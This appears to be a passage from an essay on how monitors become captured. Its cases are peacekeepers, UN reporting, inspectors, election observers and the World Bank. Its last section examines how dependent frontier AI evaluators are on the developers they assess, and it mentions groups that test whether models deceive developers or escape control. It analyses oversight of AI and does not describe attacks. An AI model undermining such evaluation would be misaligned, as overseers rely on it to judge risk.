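A mission can come to depend on the local economy, so corrupt individuals are only part of the problem. Serb forces besieged Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital, for three and a half years from 1992, and more than 12,000 people died. *Blue Helmets and Black Markets*, by the political scientist Andreas, describes how goods still got through. UN soldiers held the airport and many of the crossing points. The Brown Daily Herald's *IR experts discuss professor's new book* (2008) quotes Andreas as saying they were "gatekeepers formally but they also become black-market helpers". A Wilson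 Center summary of one of his talks mentions Ukrainian and French soldiers in particular. Local UN employees used their passes mainly to smuggle money.

A siege makes this trade very profitable. If a carton of cigarettes costs 10 marks outside the city and 50 inside, whoever can carry it across makes 40 marks, and can share them with the people who let him pass. The profit disappears if the siege ends, because the price inside falls towards 10, but nobody can trade if the siege stops all goods from getting in. Traders therefore do best when the siege continues and some goods still get through. According to Brown University's summary of the book, the trade prolonged the war and served interests on all sides.

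Most of the soldiers went home after a few months, so they probably had less influence on the length of the war than the commanders and criminals they dealt with. But they could decide who and what got past their posts.

The whole mission also depended on the besiegers. The UN had taken over the airport in June 1992 under an agreement with the Bosnian Serbs, who could stop aid flights whenever they liked by shelling it. To keep the agreement and continue feeding the people inside the city, peacekeepers helped enforce the siege by stopping residents from escaping across the runway at night.

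There is less evidence about how any of this affected the mission's reports. A soldier who takes a share of the cigarettes is unlikely to record them, and officials who need the runway kept open have a reason to be careful about what they say. But these are inferences, and the mission's leaders may have been cautious for other reasons. In 1999, the UN's review of the massacre at Srebrenica, another besieged Bosnian town, blamed an ideology of impartiality that had persisted even in the face of attempted genocide. Officials could have held that view whether or not anyone at the airport sold cigarettes.

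### ECOMOG's allies in Liberia

Some peacekeeping forces favor one side before they arrive. In August 1990, West African states sent a monitoring group, ECOMOG, to Liberia, although there was no ceasefire to monitor. Charles Taylor's rebels held most of the country and were close to taking the capital, Monrovia. Nigeria provided most of the troops, and its military ruler had been friendly with Liberia's president, Samuel Doe. Taylor concluded that the force had come to stop him from winning, and attacked it.

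Another faction killed Doe that September, but ECOMOG stayed. When Taylor attacked Monrovia again in October 1992, ECOMOG fought beside the remains of Doe's army and ULIMO, a militia that Doe's supporters had founded. This gave ECOMOG more fighters and people who knew the country, but it also meant the monitors were now allied with two of the factions they were supposed to monitor, both of which had killed civilians. In a 1993 report, Human Rights Watch's Africa division credited ECOMOG with restoring some order in Monrovia, but criticised it for working with these factions and for air attacks that hit hospitals and relief convoys.

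ECOMOG soldiers also gained a reputation for looting. Liberians joked that the name stood for "Every Car or Movable Object Gone". Critics accused the force of stripping iron-ore machinery from the port of Buchanan and shipping it abroad for sale. Taking a side and making money reinforced each other, because a force that controls a port as a combatant has no neutral observers to worry about.

In June 1993, gunmen killed nearly 600 displaced people near Harbel, in territory that ECOMOG had recently taken. Many people immediately blamed Taylor, but a UN panel later concluded that soldiers from the Liberian army, ECOMOG's ally, had done it. Because ECOMOG was fighting alongside those soldiers, it had good reason not to look hard for evidence against them, even if nobody ordered it to ignore such evidence.

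Later that year the UN sent a few hundred observers, partly to verify that the ECOMOG peacekeeping force was applying a new peace agreement impartially. But the observers were unarmed and relied on ECOMOG for protection.

### The UN and the Congolese army in 2009

ECOMOG chose its allies during a war, but in Congo the UN Security Council chose MONUC's ally by telling the mission to support the national army against armed groups. The council had also told MONUC to protect civilians. In March 2009 the army began an offensive against Rwandan Hutu militiamen in the eastern provinces, and MONUC supplied food, fuel and transport.

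The army had just absorbed thousands of fighters from a rebel group, the National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP). Less than a year earlier, an Indian officer in charge of a UN base had publicly expressed sympathy for the CNDP, and MONUC (2008) condemned his remarks as a clear failure of impartiality. MONUC was now supplying an army that included CNDP units. One of their commanders was Bosco Ntaganda, whom the International Criminal Court wanted to arrest.

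Human Rights Watch documented the killing of more than 1,400 civilians in the region between January and September 2009. Government soldiers and their allies killed about half of them, some before MONUC's support began, and the Hutu militia killed most of the others. That December, Human Rights Watch (2009) called the operations' toll on civilians catastrophic and asked the UN to stop supporting operations that implicated peacekeepers in war crimes.

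MONUC was better at reporting the army's abuses than at acting on them. UN lawyers warned internally in 2009 that the mission could not lawfully help units likely to commit serious abuses. The mission's human rights staff investigated the army, and in November the UN suspended support for one brigade after finding that its soldiers had killed at least 62 civilians. But those killings had begun in May, and the mission kept supplying other units. In late December the council renewed the mandate and made support conditional on the army's respect for humanitarian law.

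The alliance itself does not count as capture under the test, because any mission with those orders would have had to help the army. The slow response might count, because MONUC needed the consent of Congo's government to stay in the country, and that government did not want to hear that its offensive was killing its own citizens. Other missions have had the same problem, including the UN–African Union mission in Darfur, which underreported attacks by Sudanese government forces. It is hard to tell how much of MONUC's delay came from fear of losing the government's consent and how much from the ordinary difficulty of investigating killings in remote hills.

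The UN later applied the same conditions to its support for other national armies. Carla Ferstman, then a fellow at the United States Institute of Peace, saw a disconnect between the human rights standards the UN set for host governments' forces and those it set for the militaries that supply its peacekeepers.

### When cooperation protects people

There is a serious defence of dealing with armed groups, which control the roads. A mission that refuses can't reach the people behind their lines. Andreas said many people in Sarajevo became smugglers of a sort to get aid to those who needed it. If ECOMOG had refused all allies in October 1992, Taylor might have taken Monrovia, which was full of refugees. Supporters of MONUC's role in 2009 argued that the army would have attacked with or without the UN, and that the mission would have had no influence over soldiers it had stopped feeding.

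Taking a side can also be the right decision. A UN panel on peacekeeping argued in 2000 that impartiality means following the UN Charter and the mission's mandate, and that treating an aggressor and its victims equally can amount to complicity. On that view, peacekeepers who fire on a militia attacking a village are doing their job, even though this helps the village's defenders.

These are good arguments for cooperating with an armed group, but much weaker ones for keeping quiet about what the group does. MONUC was still supplying the Congolese army when it reported that one of the army's brigades had murdered civilians. A mission may sometimes have to hold back a public accusation so that a convoy can pass the next morning, but it can still tell the Security Council in private. Otherwise, the people who decide how many troops to send may think a district is safe when it isn't.

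Kung Fu used a crude version of the same defence. He told the BBC that the peacekeepers had given his men weapons for the security of the country, and that his militia would help look after the area in return. If he was telling the truth, a small garrison may have found it convenient to let the FNI keep order around the mines. That would have left the people living there under the control of a militia that the UN had sent the garrison to disarm.

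## How do governments bend the reports of international monitors?

A government under international scrutiny usually cares more about what the monitor publishes, because a bad report can bring sanctions, frighten investors or embarrass allies, whereas a militia beside a gold mine mostly wants peacekeepers to look away. Governments can also put pressure on monitors in ways a factory owner cannot, because they fund the organisations that monitor them, issue visas to monitors, and vote on the organisations' budgets and appointments.

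### Threatened funds: the coalition in Yemen

Every year the UN Secretary-General reports on children in armed conflict and lists the forces responsible for grave violations against them. The report published on 2 June 2016 listed both the Saudi-led coalition bombing Yemen and the Houthi rebels it was fighting. The UN had verified that 1,953 children were killed or injured in Yemen the previous year, according to The Himalayan Times' *UN takes Saudi coalition off Yemen list of child violators*. The UN attributed 60% of these casualties to the coalition, or 510 dead and 667 wounded according to Amnesty International (2016).

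On 6 June the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, took the coalition off the list until the UN and the coalition had reviewed the cases together. Three days later he publicly admitted that he had acted because of a threat to withdraw money from UN programmes (The Intercept, *U.N. Chief Admits He Removed Saudi Arabia From Child Killer List*, 2016). He did not name the source of the threat. In a letter of protest, Human Rights Watch and 19 other groups noted press reports that attributed the threat to Saudi Arabia and its allies and put the sum at hundreds of millions of dollars.

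The Saudi ambassador denied applying any pressure and said that the listing rested on "inaccurate and incomplete" information and that the removal was irreversible. A serious error in the figures would have justified a review, but Ban gave money as his reason, and the casualty figures stayed in the report, as WGBH's *Saudi Arabia Dropped From List Of Those Harming Children; U.N. Cites Pressure* (2016) points out. The same office therefore reached two different conclusions from the same evidence within four days, with a threat in between, which makes this an unusually direct case of capture.

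Ban defended his decision by saying that losing the money would have hurt other children. He said children already at risk in places such as South Sudan and Syria would "fall further into despair" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why is the UN's Ban Ki-Moon battling with Saudi Arabia?*). He may have been right about the aid, but the list became less informative. Readers could no longer tell whether an army was left off because it had spared children or because its government was a large donor.

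Amnesty International said the UN had never before removed a state it had already listed. It also mentioned that the UN had been criticized for leaving Israel out of the previous year's report, despite allegations that hundreds of children had died in Gaza. Pressure before publication is much harder to prove, since outsiders have no earlier version to compare with the published one. Ban's successor put the coalition back on the list in 2017, in a new section for forces that were taking steps to protect children. He removed it in 2020, citing a fall in casualties.

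### The host's consent: Darfur

The joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, UNAMID, could work only where the Sudanese government let it. In April 2014, *Foreign Policy* published a series of articles based on documents from Aicha Elbasri, who had resigned after eight months as the mission's spokeswoman. She accused the mission of hiding crimes by government forces. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court then called for a public inquiry, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN urged to probe alleged cover-ups and manipulations by its mission* (2014), and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a review team.

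The United Nations' *Report of the Review Team into Allegations of Manipulation of Reporting* (2014) traces how 16 incidents during Elbasri's time in the job were reported, from the mission's patrols up to the Security Council. The team could not sustain her allegations in 11 incidents, either because other documents contradicted them or because it interpreted the events differently. It found faults in the other five.

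At Sigili, members of a pro-government militia threatened to find and kill people from the Zaghawa ethnic group travelling in a UN convoy. The UN mission told headquarters that the convoy had turned back because it lost time at a checkpoint. At Kushina, the mission reported that two government attack helicopters had flown aggressively over a convoy, but left out the government's threat to bomb it. The mission verified attacks, rapes and looting in four villages around Tawilla, but never sent the verification report to headquarters. It also did not tell headquarters about evidence that government Border Guards had joined an attack at Hashaba. UN headquarters described the people who killed peacekeepers at the mission's base in Muhajeria as "unidentified assailants", despite considerable evidence that they were pro-government forces.

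The review team found no evidence of an intentional cover-up, but it told the mission to stop censoring itself. VICE News described the same findings as purposeful withholding of information. VICE's harsher description seems fairer for Sigili, because the mission reported a death threat as a traffic delay. In some of the other incidents, officers may have been following a rule that looked reasonable.

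The mission did not name an attacker until it had verified who it was. This rule favored the government, whose attacks were harder to verify because it routinely stopped peacekeepers from reaching the places where civilians said they had been attacked. Government forces could raid a village, close the road and remain "unidentified", even if every officer applied the rule honestly. The mission could have avoided much of this bias by reporting what witnesses had said about the attackers and that soldiers had blocked its patrol.

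Staff also feared that they would face travel restrictions and visa delays if they criticised the government. The mission's head of communications never got a visa and worked from Ethiopia. The review team cancelled a trip to Darfur after its visas came late, though it also said it could collect the information by telephone and email.

Elbasri had picked out the 16 incidents because they troubled her, so the five faulty reports among them don't give an error rate for the mission as a whole. The team worked for the UN, under a former peacekeeping official, so its members had some reason to prefer their mild conclusion about intent.

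### A bribe at the oil terminal

From 1996 to 2003, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil despite sanctions, provided the money went into a UN-controlled account, mainly for buying food and medicine. Saddam Hussein's government gained more from oil the UN didn't know about, because it could keep the cash. The UN hired a Dutch company, Saybolt, to check how much oil each tanker loaded. Mina al-Bakr, a terminal in the Gulf, had no meters, so the UN relied entirely on Saybolt's inspectors there.

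In May and August 2001, the tanker *Essex* loaded 1.8 million barrels of oil that the UN had approved, and then more than 200,000 barrels that it had not, on each occasion. Iraq earned nearly €9.4 million from the extra oil. *Report on Programme Manipulation* (2005), from the Independent Inquiry Committee led by Paul Volcker, concluded that Iraq had paid Saybolt's team leader at the terminal, Armando Carlos Oliveira, $105,819 in bribes to keep quiet.

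That was little more than 1% of what Iraq made. Iraq could have paid many times as much and still profited, so the UN could hardly have outbid it with a bonus for honesty. A meter, or a check by a second company when the tanker reached port, would have been a cheaper safeguard.

The evidence against Oliveira is strong but not complete. Iraqi government letters from March and April 2002 refer to the payments, and Iraqi officials had no obvious reason to invent them then. The former oil minister later confirmed the arrangement in interviews. Someone in the ministry could still have kept part of the money. Oliveira left for Lisbon less than a day after the minister gave him a letter to ease his departure from Iraq, and he deposited $5,000 in cash in his bank account that month. He denied taking bribes or knowing about the extra oil, and said he often travelled with that much cash. A fellow inspector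 said nobody needed it at the terminal.

The ship's captain exposed the scheme in September 2001, when he wrote to the UN and enclosed two sets of shipping documents for each voyage. The UN office running the programme passed his letter to Saybolt. Eight days after first hearing of the complaint, the company finished its own investigation, which relied largely on Oliveira's denials and cleared him. The UN office adopted this conclusion without investigating, although a UN lawyer warned that the UN had to examine Saybolt's conduct too.

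Saybolt's managers may have been sincere. The oil minister said they knew nothing about the bribes, and the company suspended Oliveira in 2005 when new evidence appeared. But Saybolt had a reason to believe him, because his guilt would have put its contract at risk. Saybolt's general counsel told the U.S. Senate that the company had won the contract through competitive bidding, whereas Volcker's committee found that the award was political and overrode UN rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds 'Tainted' Deals in 'Oil-for-Food' Program*.

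### Caviar and consultancy fees

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe consists of members of national parliaments, who debate human rights and help observe elections in the Council's member states. In 2012 the European Stability Initiative, a think tank in Berlin, accused Azerbaijan of "caviar diplomacy", its term for using gifts and money to silence criticism in the assembly.

The assembly appointed three former judges to investigate in 2017, when Italian prosecutors were already pursuing one of its former members. Their report (Independent Investigation Body, 2018) concluded that the gifts had mattered less than the nickname suggests. Members and staff had received caviar and other presents, but these were mostly symbolic, and some recipients shared them with colleagues or threw them away. No witness admitted to feeling obliged to do anything in return. This is weak evidence,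 since people are poor judges of what influences them, but such small gifts are also unlikely to explain years of favourable votes.

Money is one possible means of influence. Luca Volontè, an Italian who led the centre-right group in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, received more than €2 million from Azerbaijani sources. He worked to defeat a critical report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan, which the assembly rejected in January 2013. Six days after the vote, he emailed an Azerbaijani politician to ask whether the politician had forgotten him since the victory. Volontè said the payments were for consultancy. The judges who investigated the case found substantial grounds to suspect corruption but drew no firm conclusion because his trial was pending. They also thought the report had failed for several reasons, including hard lobbying by both camps and many members' view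 of its author as an opponent of Azerbaijan.

Eduard Lintner, a former German member, received about €800,000 from Azerbaijan between 2012 and 2014. His organisation arranged election observers for the country and paid some of their travel costs. Karin Strenz, a serving member, went on one of these private trips in 2010 and later had business dealings with Lintner's company. She declared neither the trip nor the dealings when she joined the assembly's official observer mission in 2015.

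A Munich court has since gone further than the judges could, convicting Lintner in July 2025 and another former member, Axel Fischer, in January 2026, according to JAMnews' *Ex-German MP convicted of taking bribes from Azerbaijan receives suspended sentence*. The court found that Fischer had taken cash, passed confidential documents to Azerbaijan and voted in its favour. His conviction covers only €24,500, because German law did not punish him for the €79,000 he had received before September 2014. Fischer denied taking any money, and his lawyers said they would appeal. Lintner, who called his work legitimate lobbying, was also appealing his conviction.

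None of this settles whether money changed what the election observers wrote. The best comparison is the presidential election of October 2013, which two teams of observers assessed very differently. The election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) had 13 core staff and 30 long-term observers in the country from late August, and added 280 observers for the vote. It reported intimidation of candidates and voters and serious problems at every stage of election day. The assembly's delegation of about 30 members came for four days. Its joint statement with members of the European Parliament was far more favorable, and its final report welcomed progress but expressed concern about press freedom.

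Robert Walter, the British member who led the delegation, defended his position by noting that ODIHR had found clear signs of ballot stuffing in 37 of the 1,151 polling stations it visited, and none in the other 97% or so. But people who stuff ballot boxes usually try to do it when no foreigner is watching, so fraud seen at 37 stations suggests more elsewhere. Walter also thought that visiting politicians should report what they saw on the day and leave the months before to others. This division of labour is legitimate if readers understand it, but it is misleading if the public takes praise for an orderly polling day as approval of an election in which opponents could not campaign freely.

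The judges found that Walter had an undeclared conflict of interest. His wife had led a British trade mission to Azerbaijan in 2011, and he had used his position to help the mission meet senior officials. They found no improper conduct by the rest of his delegation in 2013, and said they could not judge whether its statement was accurate. Some members sincerely believed that mild criticism would keep Azerbaijan in the Council of Europe and gradually improve the country. Observers are not captured if they would write the same mild report about a country that had paid nobody, though the report may still be wrong.

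### When the institution wants something

Governments can sometimes influence a monitor without bribes or threats because its leaders want something from them. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Staff converted laws and procedures into scores, so changing a few answers could move a country several places.

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report. In late 2017, shortly before the next edition came out, the draft ranked it 85th. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support was important. Chinese officials had complained about the country's ranking. Staff changed some of China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and the published report ranked China 78th again.

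The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank's board and reported in September 2021 that pressure had come from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and from an adviser, Simeon Djankov. It also found that staff had changed data for the edition published in 2019 to make Saudi Arabia the most improved economy instead of Jordan. It attributed this to pressure from inside the Bank and noted that Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advisory work.

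Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the report on China, said publicly that she had not pressed him to change the data and that WilmerHale had used only part of what he told it. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

Separately from the dispute over Georgieva's role, the Bank's own review had already concluded in December 2020 that China should have ranked 85th. Someone could innocently ask for a last check of an important country's figures, and coding laws involves judgement. But the Bank did not search as hard for favourable corrections for countries whose money it didn't need. A check applied only to important members will tend to raise their scores, even if each correction is defensible.

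Bank staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two years after the China report. Some told WilmerHale that they had feared retaliation. The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released the firm's findings.

### Inspectors working for the other side

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent most of the 1990s looking for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid material from it, so UNSCOM needed intelligence about where to look. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and the United States supplied much of the intelligence and equipment.

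From the mid-1990s, some UNSCOM inspectors carried scanners to record radio traffic from Iraqi units thought to be moving weapons. These units also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to remove. In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own purposes. That March, the *Post* reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's video-monitoring system and spied on the Iraqi military for years without telling UNSCOM.

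The reports relied heavily on unnamed officials and former inspectors, including Scott Ritter, who had resigned in a dispute over American policy. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for the United States. American officials said their help had served the search for weapons. There is good evidence that the United States collected intelligence through UNSCOM, but much less evidence that it changed what UNSCOM reported.

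The United States was one of the relying parties, as a permanent member of the Security Council, and not the party under inspection, so this is not capture as defined earlier. But the effect on trust was similar. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies as an excuse for refusing them entry, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. Council members who opposed American policy also had a new reason to doubt what UNSCOM told them.

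The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let UN inspectors return until November 2002. By then the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. This change weakened the inspectors' ties to their home governments, though the new body still needed intelligence from some of those governments.

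### How common is bias among election observers?

These cases came to light because something went badly wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often governments succeed. The political scientist Judith Kelley has the best data on one kind of monitor, election observers. For *Monitoring Democracy* (2012), she collected information on more than 600 election observation missions and 1,300 national elections from 1975 to 2004.

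Kelley compared observers' verdicts with how serious the reported irregularities were, since some organisations may give more favourable verdicts simply because they visit cleaner elections. The comparison used the observers' own detailed reports and the US State Department's human rights reports. Observers often listed grave problems in the body of a report but still endorsed the election in its summary.

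She found that politics influenced even well-regarded organisations. They tended to be more lenient when their member states or donors had an interest in the country. They were also gentler on subtle manipulation than on open fraud, and gentler on elections in countries that seemed to be moving towards democracy. The bias varied a great deal. Intergovernmental organisations were generally less critical than private groups, and those with many undemocratic members were the least critical.

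Ukraine's presidential run-off in November 2004 is an extreme example. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics led by Russia, called it legitimate. The OSCE's observers said it fell far short of democratic standards. Ukraine's supreme court annulled the result because of fraud.

Some of the leniency has an explanation other than capture. Kelley found that observers were more likely to endorse an election if there had been violence in the weeks before it, perhaps because they feared that condemning the result would cause more. The data also have limits, since the State Department has its own politics and observers usually go only where a government invites them. Her data end in 2004, so they cannot show whether the standards that many observer organisations adopted in 2005 have helped.

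Some bias is common among election observers, but systematic approval of bad elections is concentrated in certain organisations. A government can exploit this by inviting observers it expects to be lenient, much as a bond issuer shops among agencies for a good rating. According to ESI, ODIHR was the only one of more than 40 observer missions to find serious problems with Azerbaijan's 2013 election.

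### What brought these cases to light

Most of the exposures began with someone who had seen the original information and could show that the official account differed from it. Elbasri had the mission's internal reports, the captain had two sets of shipping documents, and the World Bank's staff had the earlier data. All of them took a risk, and none could undo the effects of the official report. Ban's case was different because he published the list before he changed it, so anyone could see the change.

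A second monitor can reveal what the first left out, without a leak. The Security Council learned of the threat to bomb the convoy at Kushina from a separate UN panel of experts on Sudan, one of whose members was in the convoy. ODIHR's findings showed how much the assembly's delegation had left out. But readers still have to decide which report to believe, and Azerbaijan could quote the more favourable one. A second monitor is most useful when it depends on different people for money and access and publishes enough detail for others to check its findings.

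Outside inquiries mostly came later, after a leak or press report had made silence embarrassing. They could obtain records that no journalist or rival monitor could demand. Volcker's committee had bank records, as well as Iraqi government files that it could read only because that government had fallen. Italian prosecutors used bank transfers to trace the payments Volontè received. Without the power to obtain such records, they might have found only that he held unusual opinions about Azerbaijan.

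## How dependent are AI evaluators on the companies they assess?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars. The organisations that evaluate these models are mostly small and young, and they can usually access an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

### Who evaluates frontier models?

METR is a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). It measures what AI agents can do without human help and studies whether developers could lose control of them. Transluce and SecureBio are also nonprofits. Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology, because a model that can help a vaccine researcher might also help someone make a weapon.

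Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, though people often group it with the nonprofits. Such a company can have shareholders and make profits but also commits to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors to build products, and reserved one board seat for a director independent of both the company and its funders. It will reserve a second when the board grows.

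Other evaluators are ordinary businesses. Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns, is placing staff inside Anthropic. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific work, raised $40 million in August 2026. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In November 2026 it became one of OpenAI's first four embedded assessors, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce.

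Governments have their own evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office. They don't need developers' money, but they share people and funds with the private evaluators. The British institute has given METR money and hired Apollo to develop tests for deception. METR has a contract to advise the European office. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant to another group, Apart Research, to run tests for the European office, so donors pay for some of the regulator's work.

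### The mapping of 519 evaluations

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, a report on the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside.

The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and developers funded some of them. Most of the money came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. Two evaluators with the same main donor may share a reason to be lenient or harsh, so a second evaluator's opinion may not be independent of the first's. But concentration is not itself evidence of bias, since few donors were interested in this work until recently.

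The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss undisclosed payments. Developers also write the system cards and decide which evaluations to cite, so the 68% describes what they report about their own models. The share for all published evaluations could be quite different, because outsiders also publish elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covered subjects such as bias, privacy and labour, found 248 third-party sources and 186 release reports from developers.

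### Fees

Apollo Research charges the developers it evaluates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says it generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo refuses payments that depend on the result, as well as developers' grants or investments outside its evaluation contracts.

These rules make it hard for a developer to buy a particular finding, but the developer can still decline to hire Apollo again. In terms of the honesty condition, the rules address the side payment, b, but not the value of future business, V. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

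Anthropic also pays for Faculty's work. It said the work was too urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

Evaluators have a reasonable case for charging fees, because evaluations cost money and raising donations takes time that could go into doing them. In December 2024, Apollo Research was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it reported that it was still looking for long-term donors and that its leaders spent a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

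### Donors with stakes in AI

METR takes no payment for its assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, which came to $13.6 million in 2024. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024), METR announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, evidently not all of it counted in that year's total. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Commitments are promises and may cover several years, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 2024 total. But METR clearly needs developers' money less than it did two years ago.

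METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule, as worded on its website, does not cover investors or former employees who still own shares. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Some critics think this means METR is not independent. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claims that METR is on Anthropic's payroll because Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, owns more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds much of the field. His figures are unverified, and money from a foundation that owns Anthropic stock is not payment from Anthropic. METR does not name Good Ventures among its donors, but its list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which distribute money from other donors.

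A milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Good Ventures has provided 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. If that is roughly right, a collapse in Anthropic's value could reduce funding for the field in which METR's staff have made their careers, even if METR itself never received money from Good Ventures.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks how people would feel about a body that assessed oil companies with money from charities funded by oil investors. He says he objects to the structure, whatever the individuals intend. The comparison is fair as far as public trust goes. But many donors to AI evaluators give because they fear what AI might do, which gives them a reason to want unfavorable findings, and a foundation can't spend its gains on personal luxuries.

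Donors may have more influence over what evaluators study than over what they find. A forum comment on *What's the deal with evals* suggests that funders favour evaluations partly because AI companies like and will use them, and partly because the funders want to stay friends with those companies.

### Free use of models

Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. METR gets many tokens free. An auditor doesn't pay to look at a client's books, so it would be odd to charge METR for testing a model. But METR also uses the free tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them more like an in-kind donation.

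In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged that free use of models and its work with unreleased ones gave it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". With its new commitments, it could presumably buy more of the tokens it needs for public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones.

### Access

METR depends on developers mainly for access. Its list of publications, METR's *Updates*, shows eight assessments of particular developers between March and November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still pay its staff, but it would lose most of this work. The inspector who earned nearly all her income from one silo owner was in a similar position, except that she depended on him for fees rather than access.

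The developers' advantage shows in the deadlines. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, although 20 or more are often necessary under the standard it follows. It narrowed the assessment and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He is also the first independent director of Apollo, one of the evaluators.

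A short deadline may not be a punishment, since a developer racing its rivals would also rush an evaluator it liked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives more direct evidence that dependence affects METR's decisions. It says that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise, including the offer of a "silent exit" to participating companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an evaluator that depended on companies for access would make this kind of concession and would see each one as a reasonable exchange for access.

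Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees stay silent about a problem, evaluators may not know to ask about it.

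*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards there are good enough. Embedded evaluators can see much more, but they have more to lose if they displease the developer. An Illinois bill, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the bill's requirements. This would guarantee work for some auditor, but it would not guarantee that a developer rehires one whose previous audit displeased it.

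### Shares

An evaluator's employee who owns shares in a developer could lose money by writing a damaging report about it. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of it. This is the easiest conflict to deal with, if staff declare what they own and the evaluator has someone else who can do the work.

Developers can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the worry is the reverse of capture, since one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

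### Jobs and friendships

People move between developers and evaluators in both directions. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR in 2026. Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, where he worked on a report that covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion before he co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model.

Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators' own standard misses most of this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, asks in its voluntary standard, AEF-1, whether anyone working on an evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

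This gap mattered in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still no. METR let the evaluator contribute but disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them.

An evaluator's talks about a future job at a company are probably more worrying than a past job there, as the Australian study of nursing-home inspectors suggests. A former employee can also be a better evaluator, because she knows where to look and which answers to distrust. AI companies make the same argument for hiring from the small group of people who understand these models. It is a good argument for letting former employees evaluate, but it doesn't justify letting someone evaluate her next employer.

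Many evaluators and AI company employees are also friends. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from a research centre where some of those employees also work. SE Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

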